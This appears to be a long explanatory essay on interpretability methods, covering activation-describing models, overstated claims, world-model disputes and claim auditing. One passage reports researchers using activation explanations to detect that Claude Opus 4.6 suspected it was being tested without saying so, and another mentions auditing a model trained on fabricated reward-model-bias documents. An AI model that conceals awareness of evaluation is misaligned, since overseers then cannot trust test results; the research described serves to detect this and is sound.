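In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether descriptions written from a target model's activations convey information that can be obtained only by looking inside that model. They took six types of factual question from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target and the describer, the model that reads the activations, were copies of the same model. For comparison, an ordinary copy saw the input text and the question but no activations.

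| What the answering model receives | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, after LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, without training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model did at least as well as the describers on these questions, so a good score is not evidence that the describers use information from the target model, though they may still use it.

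Li and colleagues then checked whether a describer could recover the input text. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from layer-15 activations and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method's accuracy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA describer at the same layer. They write that reconstruction "always outperforms" the describers in this comparison, which overstates the result, because in their table the LatentQA describer is ahead on both questions about athletes, by 0.68 to 0.58 and 0.83 to 0.76.

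The next experiment tested the describer on facts that only the target had been trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, trained the target on their biographies, and gave it each person's name. When the attributes fitted each name's associations, the LatentQA describer got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it got 3% right. When both the names and the attributes were made up, its accuracy was zero on all six attributes.

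The zeros could have occurred either because the describer failed to read the facts or because the facts were not in those activations in a readable form. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even linear probes, which have no knowledge of their own, scored only 25% on a related dataset.

The result of a reversed version of the experiment is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues trained the describer, but not the target, on facts about the made-up people, so a faithful describer would have had nothing to report. The LatentQA describer still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been guesses from a short list of options, but none can have come from the target.

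Newer describers do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and used describers trained only on the original models. The describers were about 14% accurate on the open models, compared with about 5% without training, and 35% accurate on Claude Haiku 3.5. This is evidence that they recovered some planted facts, though most of their answers were wrong.

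*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies text reconstruction as one reason such systems remain hard to evaluate. It also criticizes the LatentQA data and the training task of predicting nearby tokens. That task directly trains the describer to recover text, so it may raise scores without improving access to privileged information.

### How often the descriptions are false

NLA explanations include many claims about the input text, which researchers can check against the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6, using a smaller Claude model as the judge. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source.

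*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details were. A claim like "the text concerns Korean history" is therefore more likely to be correct than one like "the text quotes King Jungjong."

The follow-up also trained two new NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. One started from Claude's normal guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false.

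| Starting guesses | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The second NLA rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were false. A sentence like "The explanation captures 70% of the activation" may be accurate about the reconstruction but is very weak evidence that the explanation is true.

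Part of the reason may be that a few correct words account for most of the FVE. Even the deliberately false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes the end of the text, the FVE was still 0.67.

The 7.6% probably doesn't apply to larger systems. The follow-up used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had for the same model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their own NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to determine whether an individual claim is true.

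These rates all concern claims about the input text. Researchers mostly want to know what the target model was planning or suspecting, which they can't check against the prompt.

Made-up details can be harder to spot when a describer is asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained describers to answer questions and found that small changes in wording moved their scores by up to 10 percentage points. They suggest that a question gives the describer a cue for building a plausible answer.

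### Controls for reading and guessing

Four comparisons help to establish where a description came from.

| Control | Procedure | Meaning of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | Ask the question with empty placeholders | The question or general knowledge is enough |
| Shuffled activations | Insert activations from an unrelated text | The answer does not depend on the original activations |
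| Input text only | Give an ordinary model the text and the question | The answer requires no access to the target |
| Planted facts | Teach the target facts that the describer has never seen | The information came from the target, if guessing is unlikely |

Suppose a describer is right 60% of the time with the correct activations and 35% with shuffled ones, while a text-only model is right 58% of the time. The describer does use the activations, since its accuracy falls by 25 points when they are shuffled. But it could have achieved nearly all of its score by recovering the text from them, so the result wouldn't support a claim about what the target model knows or believes.

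The scoring should be fair to the text-only model. Li and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which disadvantaged ordinary models because they tend to give longer answers.

Planted facts are a useful control only if the describer doesn't already know them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fabricated documents about an Oxford study. The fictional study listed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the study, although the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. But the describer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it already knew about the study. The result supports the claim that the audited model knows about the study, which is what an auditor wants to find out, but it doesn't show that a particular activation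 encoded the study.

A describer's failure to find something is also weak evidence that it is absent. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers inserted activations from documents into Qwen3-4B. When asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty, but when asked to continue a scientific abstract, it produced text that contained information about the topic. The researchers had also planned a comparison with LatentQA but could not get the released code to work, and they did not count this as evidence that trained describers fail.

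### Uses and present standing

The main argument for these tools is that they can suggest hypotheses nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples confirmed the problem, so it didn't matter much whether every sentence in the explanations was true.

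Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening. An NLA explanation mentioned "rabbit" before Opus 4.6 finished a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is limited evidence of a plan, because adding a "mouse" direction might promote the word "mouse" even if the model had no plan. In a second experiment, the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, even though neither word names the answer.

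The same team used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested changed the rate of flagged transcripts in the expected direction.

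The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag 39% of transcripts, and sampling 100 would flag 63%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The evidence supports the claim that NLA explanations mentioned testing more often on this evaluation than in ordinary use, but not the claim that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

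NLAs also use too much compute to read every token during a large training run, because they take about 500 tokens of output to describe each activation.

Demand for such tools is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future pre-release audits to check whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. They suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and checking those hypotheses with other methods.

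## Claims that go beyond the model and data tested

A sentence can overstate a sound result by extending it to models and texts that nobody tested, or by describing it with a word that implies more than the researchers measured. "Language models know when a patient is in danger" does both if the evidence is a classifier trained on one model's activations.

### What can carry over to another model

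The number of a head cannot carry over. As Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If someone trained GPT-2 small again from different random starting values (a new seed), there would be no reason to expect head 9.6 to copy names. So before asking whether a finding generalises, researchers have to decide which part of it could. Trott lists five possibilities:

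| Aspect | Question about the second model |
|---|---|
| Function | Does it have heads that do the same thing? |
| Position | Are they in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? |
| Development | Do they appear at the same point in training? |
| Relation | Do they work with the same kinds of other heads? |
| Configuration | Do they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations? |

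Trott describes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond, and treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Induction heads correspond well across models in four of the five ways. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar points in training. They also depend on previous-token heads, by definition.

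Trott then tested position and development on previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine seeds, with 16 saved versions from different points in training. Trott ran the models on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. A head's score on a sentence was the share of its attention that went to the previous token, averaged over every token except the first.

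In all four model sizes, the highest-scoring head began to specialise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The average correlation was 0.99 between curves for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between curves for models of different sizes. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will resemble each other.

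Position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and the four model sizes had little in common beyond some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Using a different score also changed Trott's results on position, but not on timing.

Trott tested only attention patterns, not what the heads contribute to the models' predictions, and so did not test function, which is the minimum requirement. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same data. The evidence supports "Previous-token attention appears after about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters", but not the same claim about language models in general.

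A result that holds for nine out of nine seeds can still fail for others. If a share $p$ of all possible seeds has a property, the chance that nine random seeds all have it is $p^9$. This is still about 5% when $p$ is 0.72, so nine successes out of nine are compatible with more than a quarter of all seeds lacking the property, and a single success is compatible with almost any share.

No such calculation is available for language models as a whole, because nobody has a random sample of them. Companies and laboratories choose which models to release for their own reasons. Trott compares this problem to one in cognitive science, which long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

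A researcher may care about only one model, for example because millions of people use it. Automated tools could also make it easy to analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble each other. A claim about one model is easier to word, though, because it only has to name that model.

Claims should also be limited to the prompts tested. A label for neuron 221 in BERT would have needed to name the dataset, because the examples that activated the neuron most strongly differed between datasets.

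### Words that carry a theory

Some words, such as "mechanistic", can imply a claim that no experiment tested. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word in interpretability research. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. A reader who knows only the narrow meaning may assume that a "mechanistic analysis" involved interventions when the researchers only observed activations.

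*Case Studies* lists "world model", "knowledge neuron" and "deception feature" as labels that imply more than the evidence supports. "Knowledge neuron" comes from Dai and colleagues (2022), who found neurons in BERT whose suppression made the model less likely to fill in a fact correctly. The name suggests that the neuron stores the fact, but an effect on the model's answer is not enough to show that. The same applies when editing a layer's weights changes an answer.

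The term "deception feature" is ambiguous. The feature might be active when the model processes a passage about a liar in a novel, when it detects that a user is lying, or when it is about to mislead someone. Most readers would assume the last meaning, but tests on texts about deception can't show that the feature is active when the model is about to mislead someone.

More data won't justify the use of some terms. *Case Studies* gives the example of "gender bias circuits", which researchers have tried to locate and remove. The components involved also handle legitimate information about gender, such as which pronoun refers to a queen. If the bias and the legitimate information are not separable inside the model, no experiment will find a component that handles only the bias.

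### The Othello board

The best-known dispute over the term "world model" concerns Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8×8 grid and flip any opposing discs they enclose. For *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves (this is not the Li team that tested activation descriptions). The network was never given the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

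The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, but linear probes were wrong on more than 20%, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes worked well if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", so the earlier failure reflected the choice of labels.

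Decoding the board didn't show that the network used it, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, and *Case Studies* rates the causal evidence as strong but incomplete.

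"World model" further implies that the network has one coherent picture of the game and applies it in every position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a network with a coherent model should accept the same continuations after both. Two Othello networks, one trained on randomly generated games and the other on championship games, both predicted legal moves almost perfectly, but only the first did well on such tests. So the phrase may suit one network but not another that learned the same task from different data.

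Defenders of the phrase can reply that they meant something narrower by it. Li and colleagues asked whether the network had memorised surface statistics or relied on an internal representation of the process that generated the moves. Their interventions favour the second, and in that sense "world representation" is a fair description. But people tend to repeat the phrase without the paper's definition, and someone who hears that "language models have world models" will probably not think of a small network and a 64-square board.

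### A model that "knows" but does not act

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between what researchers can decode from a model and what the model does. They gave two models 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can set by hand, flagged 51 (35%).

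A linear probe trained on Qwen's layer-23 activations separated hazardous cases from benign ones with 96.25% accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.982, meaning it ranked a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% from the 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points "between what the model knows and what it does".

The subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC reflects how well hazardous cases are ranked above benign ones, while the 45% is the share of hazards flagged. Qwen was right about 281 of the 400 cases (70%), so comparing accuracy with accuracy gives a smaller gap.

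Much of the gap also came from how the researchers scored the answers. Their program looked for phrases like "call your doctor" and missed equivalents like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined program, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%, and the reported gap fell from 53 points to 25. Basu and colleagues disclose this, but they report only the 53-point gap in the abstract.

The probe may also not have measured knowledge of hazards. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazards. A classifier that recognised only the source of a message would therefore be right 80% of the time. The probe was already 95.5% accurate at the first of the 28 layers, before most of the model's computation, which suggests that much of what it used was surface features of the text. Testing the probe separately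 on each source, and on a randomised copy of Qwen, would help to show how much of its accuracy remains once source and surface features are accounted for.

The second half of the study tried to turn the decoded information into better answers. These are the main results:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero, Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
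| Random concepts set to zero, Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard-related SAE features strengthened, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector added at layer 22, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector added at layer 23, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best intervention left 76% of Qwen's misses uncorrected, which is a reason not to assume that finding information in a model makes it possible to fix the model's errors. But the table is weaker evidence about whether Qwen uses the information.

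The two vector methods are nearly the same. Basu and colleagues call the first "activation patching", but in both cases they added the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the activations. If about half of the 79 misses were only differences in phrasing, as the refined program suggests, the vector may partly represent a style of answer. It was only moderately similar to the direction that separates hazards from benign cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50), and nobody tried adding that direction. The published rates cover only the hazards, so they don't show whether the steering also caused false alarms on the 256 benign cases.

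Strengthening 20 SAE features changed no outputs, and neither did strengthening random ones. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated, but a programming error that kept the change from reaching the model would produce the same result.

The paper describes Qwen as a model that "knows that it knows" and fails to act. It would be closer to the evidence to say that a probe could sort these 400 cases far better than Qwen's written answers did, and that the tested interventions corrected at most a quarter of the misses. The title also refers to "language model errors" in general, although the paper tested only two models of similar size on one task, which it lists as a limitation. One of its practical suggestions still holds, because a probe could flag cases for human review whether or not the model "knew" anything.

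*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, an advocacy website about the dangers of AI, describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Llama 3.1 8B had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active units had descriptions related to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, and suppressing those units led to the right answer. This supports a claim about that question in that model, but the claim that language models confuse decimals with Bible verses would need tests on many more questions and models.

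### "Resolved" in a policy submission

Overstated claims can also start outside research. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent the US president a statement about AI policy. The firm dismissed the concern that AI models are "black boxes", whose reasoning nobody can follow, saying that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not specify the advancements, and it repeated the claim in written evidence to the UK Parliament.

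According to If Anyone Builds It, more than a dozen other people signed the US statement, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had also made the claim to the US Senate, later conceded it was untrue. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and admitted he had not proofread the statement.

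The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which received the evidence, did not adopt the claim when it explained how the technology works. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), cites the firm on market competition. The report says people call these models black boxes because it is not always possible to trace how an input leads to an output, and it lists interpretability among the areas that still need improvement.

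Researchers have told governments and the public much the same. *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government whose contributors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, states that AI systems currently "are black boxes". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". These authors have interests too, since an unsolved problem is a reason to fund interpretability. But they are disputing the impression that their own field has succeeded, and the evidence supports them.

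People in AI safety disagreed about whether researchers were partly to blame for the investment firm's false claim. The argument began in May 2024, when Anthropic announced that it had used SAEs to find features in a large commercial model. Critics argued that headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" lead outsiders to think the problem is solved, and that this had probably contributed to the firm's claim. Others replied that Anthropic had been open about how much remained to be done, and that the investors were responsible for their own false statement. The critics accepted much of this but still thought researchers should write with possible misuse in mind, though they admitted that doing so takes effort and might not be worth it.

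The May 2024 announcement cannot have influenced a statement from 2023. Anthropic's publicity in October 2023 could have, but it concerned a single-layer model, and nobody has shown that the firm relied on it. The causal claim "Anthropic's publicity led to the claim" is therefore based on little more than timing. The firm is responsible for the word "resolved", since no one has pointed to a researcher who used it.

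### Rules for wording

Most of these problems have simple remedies, and they matter most in titles and abstracts, which travel furthest.

1. **Name the model.** Give its size and version, and the number of seeds if there was more than one. "Language models" in the plural needs a list of the models tested.
2. **Name the data.** "On 400 triage cases, half of them written by a physician" tells the reader where the result might fail.
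3. **Name the metric.** Report accuracy, AUROC and detection rate as what they are, and don't subtract one from another.
4. **Define a loaded word where it first appears, or replace it.** If the definition is too long to repeat in the abstract, the abstract should use a plainer word.

The last rule usually makes a sentence longer:

| Loaded wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The network has a world model of Othello. | Probes can read the board from the network's activations, and changing what they read changes which moves it predicts. |
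| This is a knowledge neuron for the capital of France. | Suppressing this neuron makes *Paris* less likely on the tested prompts. |
| We found a deception feature. | We found a feature that is active on stories about lying. We did not test whether it is active when the model misleads a user. |
| The model knows which patients are in danger. | A linear probe on layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign cases with 96% accuracy. |

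## Tracing each claim back to its artifact

Claim-to-artifact tracing means linking every written claim to the exact experiment, file and number it rests on. A writer has to find this evidence before matching a sentence to it, and the evidence may be one number in hundreds of result files. Authors can trace their claims before they publish, and readers can trace the claims in any paper whose code and results are public.

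### The procedure

1. **List the claims.** Copy out every claim in the abstract and the conclusion, since these are the parts that people read and repeat most.
2. **Split compound claims.** "Head 9.9 attends to the correct name and copies it to the output" makes two claims, and an attention pattern is evidence for only one of them.
3. **Link each claim to its artifact.** Write down the figure, the results file, the number in that file and the version of the code that produced it. The model checkpoint, the prompts and the random seed belong in the same record.
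4. **Record assumptions and rival explanations.** Note what must be true for the number to support the sentence, and what else could have produced the same number.
5. **Mark the claim.** It is *supported* if the artifact shows what the sentence says, and *too strong* if the artifact supports only a weaker sentence. It is *unsupported* if there is no artifact for it, and *contradicted* if the right artifact shows something else.

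Each claim has to link to the particular run it came from, because a real number can come from the wrong experiment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about fields other than interpretability, such as quantum computing and materials science. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the value somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. The rates may differ for interpretability papers by human authors, but the check would have the same weakness.

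*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types of claim, each with its own kind of support. A numerical claim should trace back to a recorded output, and a claim about the method to the code that carries it out. A citation should trace back to a real work that says what the sentence reports. A conclusion should follow from other claims by reasoning that a reader can check. For example, "We replaced the other heads' outputs with averages" is a claim about the method, so the auditor has to check in the code whether it computes averages.

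For rival explanations, it helps to start from a standard list. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim*, from the same website as *Case Studies*, suggests asking whether:

- the component is important to many tasks, not just this one
- it correlates with the behaviour without causing it
- the result comes from the network's architecture and would also appear in an untrained model
- the result reflects a regularity in the prompts
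- another method finds a different circuit

There is a serious possibility that an attention head serves many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components passed tests of necessity, but that circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily. Ablating one damaged other tasks as much as its own.

Each kind of evidence also needs its own control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines claims about whether models have access to the causes of their own behaviour when they explain it. The paper pairs each of three kinds of evidence with a control designed to test its rival explanation. All three results had looked positive but failed their controls.

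The marks "unsupported" and "contradicted" should stay separate because they call for different responses. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) combines them in a measure called claim drift, which counts both confirmed mismatches and claims that nobody could verify. The paper's automated research system had drift rates of 3.6–16.7%, lower than those of three other systems, but mostly because it had fewer unverifiable records. The combined rate is therefore a poor measure of how many claims were false. Similarly, human annotators traced more than half of the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could not.

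### An audit of five claims

The following abstract is invented, as are the files and numbers in the audit:

> GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99% of 1,000 IOI prompts. A circuit of 12 attention heads preserves 91% of the model's logit difference under resample ablation, while none of 200 random sets of 12 heads preserves more than 9%. Head 9.9 attends most to the correct name on 84% of prompts, and it is the head that identifies the indirect object.

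The three sentences contain five claims. All the files come from code version `3e7a` and use the same prompts.

| Claim | Figure, file and number | Assumption or rival explanation | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model prefers the correct name on 99% of prompts | Figure 1; `baseline.csv`; 991 of 1,000 | Compares only two names; another word may score higher than both | Supported |
| 2. The 12 heads preserve 91% of the logit difference under resample ablation | Figure 2; `circuit_mean.csv`, 91%; `circuit_resample.csv`, 64% | The heads may be important to many tasks | Contradicted |
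| 3. None of 200 random sets preserves more than 9% | Figure 2; `random_resample.csv`; highest value 9% | Random sets from the circuit's own layers might do better | Supported |
| 4. Head 9.9 attends most to the correct name on 84% of prompts | Figure 3; `attention.csv`; 840 of 1,000 | The head might prefer whichever name comes first, but the share is 85% when the correct name is first and 83% when it is second | Supported |
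| 5. Head 9.9 is the head that identifies the indirect object | Figure 4; `ablate_9_9.csv`; logit difference falls by 7% | Earlier heads may select the name, and 9.9 may only copy it | Too strong |

Claim 2 uses a real number from the wrong run. Searching the results for "91%" would not have caught the error, because the number does appear there. The corrected sentence is "A circuit of 12 attention heads preserves 64% of the model's logit difference under resample ablation and 91% under mean ablation." If there had been no resample ablation run, the claim would be unsupported instead, and the fix would be either to run the experiment or to report only the mean ablation result.

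Claim 5 assigns head 9.9 a function that no experiment tested, and "the head" implies that no other head has the same function. The evidence supports "Ablating head 9.9 lowers the mean logit difference by 7% on these prompts." Writing that the head "contributes 7%" would be risky, because backup heads may have compensated for part of the ablation's effect.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes "supported in the present experimental system" for results from a controlled experiment, and keeps "supported by independent data or experiment" for results that others have replicated. Claims 1, 3 and 4 are marked "supported" only in the first sense, because the audit compared the sentences with the authors' own files and nobody repeated the work.

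Audits take time mostly because the auditor has to reconstruct links that the authors once knew. An author can note the file name in a few seconds while writing a claim, but an outsider may need hours to work out which of two similar files produced a figure. A fixed template also helps. For findings about features, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) provides one that includes a one-sentence claim, the feature's index and top examples, the evidence from the model's behaviour, the effect of ablation or steering, and the scope.

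### Claims that depend on other claims

Every claim in the invented report can be traced directly to a file. Published claims often depend on other papers, whose claims depend on further experiments and assumptions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes source-based auditing, which means tracing these longer chains. One motivation for the proposal is the dispute over group multiplication, in which both conflicting papers had passed peer review.

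The main tool would be a claim dependency graph. A researcher links a claim to the statements it depends on, which can be as specific as a single plot in a paper. Each of those statements can have its own links. The chain stops at assumptions that everyone in the discussion accepts, though anyone who later doubts one can ask what it depends on. Researchers can label links as weak or strong, and they can keep their own versions of a graph because people disagree about what a claim depends on.

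When an assumption fails, the system would use the graph to lower its rating of every claim that depends on that assumption and alert the people who follow those claims. This would have helped, for example, when Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key of the circuit-search benchmark. The graph would have linked the claim that the search methods make mistakes to the answer key, and the correction would have reached everyone who relied on the claim.

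Lan and colleagues also suggest calculating the ratings with probabilistic logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Long chains of statements can weaken a claim more than people expect. If a claim depends on four statements all being true, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the claim has only a 66% chance ($0.9^4$). But the statements behind a claim are rarely independent, since two experiments on the same prompts share any flaw in those prompts. The weights would also be guesses at first. Lan and colleagues say people should treat the ratings only as suggestions.

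They illustrate an audit with an imaginary hospital study, in which researchers used activation patching to find the components that help a model label patients as urgent. The auditors fix the model version, the seeds and the code, check the prompts, and reproduce the main result. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of "urgent". When they use the difference between the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the components the study identified have almost no effect or a negative one.

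A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has three possible answers, "urgent", "not urgent" and "unclear", each with a logit of 2. The probability of "urgent" is then 33%. If a patch lowers the logit of "unclear" to 0 and changes nothing else, the probability of "urgent" rises to

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^2 + e^0} \approx 47\%,$$

although the model still doesn't prefer "urgent" to "not urgent". In such a case every number in the paper would trace to the right file, and the claim would still fail because of an assumption about the metric. This is why the procedure records assumptions as well as files.

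### What a checklist can catch

The dependency graph is only a proposal, but Lan and colleagues did build a small checklist tool. A language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and decides whether it gives evidence on ten points. They tried it on a toy explanation of an IOI circuit, which passed eight:

| Point | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims a minimal or sparse circuit | Passed |
| The circuit is sufficient | Passed |
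| The circuit is necessary | Passed |
| The circuit is small | Passed |
| The result holds on new or different data | Passed |
| The examples are not cherry-picked | Passed |
| Patching or ablation confirms the effect | Passed |
| The result beats a null baseline | Passed |
| The result holds for several random seeds | Failed |
| The search explored different ways of breaking ties | Failed |

When components have tied scores, the order in which a program removes them can determine which circuit it finds. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, most of the overlap between the two models they compared disappeared.

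The eight passes are harder to interpret. One means only that the explanation describes the circuit as small. The other seven mean that the text mentions suitable evidence, because the tool doesn't open any results. It could pass claim 2 in the invented report for sufficiency, whichever file the 91% came from. Lan and colleagues tested the tool on one toy example, so we don't know how often it is right.

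Critics worry that such checklists become a ritual, with authors learning which phrases will pass. Lan and colleagues share this concern, warning against a false sense of rigour, and want checklists to be one consideration among many. The risk is smaller if authors must give the location of the evidence instead of ticking a box. An author can tick "compared with a baseline" out of habit, but to name the file with the baseline result, they need to have run the baseline, and a reader can check the file.

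### Reviewing a claim after publication

Peer review usually ends when a paper appears, but much of what people now know about the IOI circuit came later. Lan and colleagues call for continuous review, in which researchers keep commenting on and revising a claim for as long as others rely on it. They propose a shared website for results too small for a paper, including critiques, failed experiments, replications and half-finished extensions. Users could comment on a single plot, and each important claim could have its own page collecting evidence from different papers.

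Researchers already post some of this follow-up work on forums and social media, where it is easy to lose. The proposal cites a comment by a researcher who had retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, much less than the published faithfulness score had suggested. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Under the proposal, the result would appear next to the claim, and someone else could take up the question.

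Checking other people's work brings little prestige, so the website would give reviewers a public record of their contributions, much as programmers have on code-sharing sites. Verified experts could comment anonymously. Over time, users would turn advice that keeps proving useful into guidelines. Each guideline's page would show the evidence for and against it. The plan depends on people taking part, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no users yet.

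Another objection is that standards are premature in a field whose methods change every year. Lan and colleagues reply that general methods such as activation patching have lasted, and that guidelines can start as drafts and change with the evidence. This reply is more convincing for some standards than for others. If the field had agreed in 2022 that a good circuit must score at least 85% under mean ablation, the threshold would have been a poor one, because scores turned out to depend heavily on the method. A rule requiring authors to state their ablation method would still be useful. Early standards are therefore safer when they specify what to record and leave open what counts as a good result.

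### Stating the assumptions in the paper

Auditors often have to guess the assumptions behind a claim. Lin and Liu, who found no section on identification assumptions in any paper they audited, want authors to supply them. They borrow the idea from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to state the conditions under which its data reveal that effect. They have five requirements:

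1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy for identifying the cause, such as activation patching.
3. The main text has a numbered list of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or state what finding would count against it.
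5. The authors discuss what remains of their conclusions if key assumptions fail.

The list is separate because the usual metrics don't test these assumptions. Lin and Liu give four examples. In causal abstraction, one of the methods they cover, researchers match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR.

| Method | Usual metric | Assumption left untested | Why the metric doesn't test it |
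|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The components account for all causal pathways, and the patch activates no dormant one | The effect may travel through a dormant or parallel pathway |
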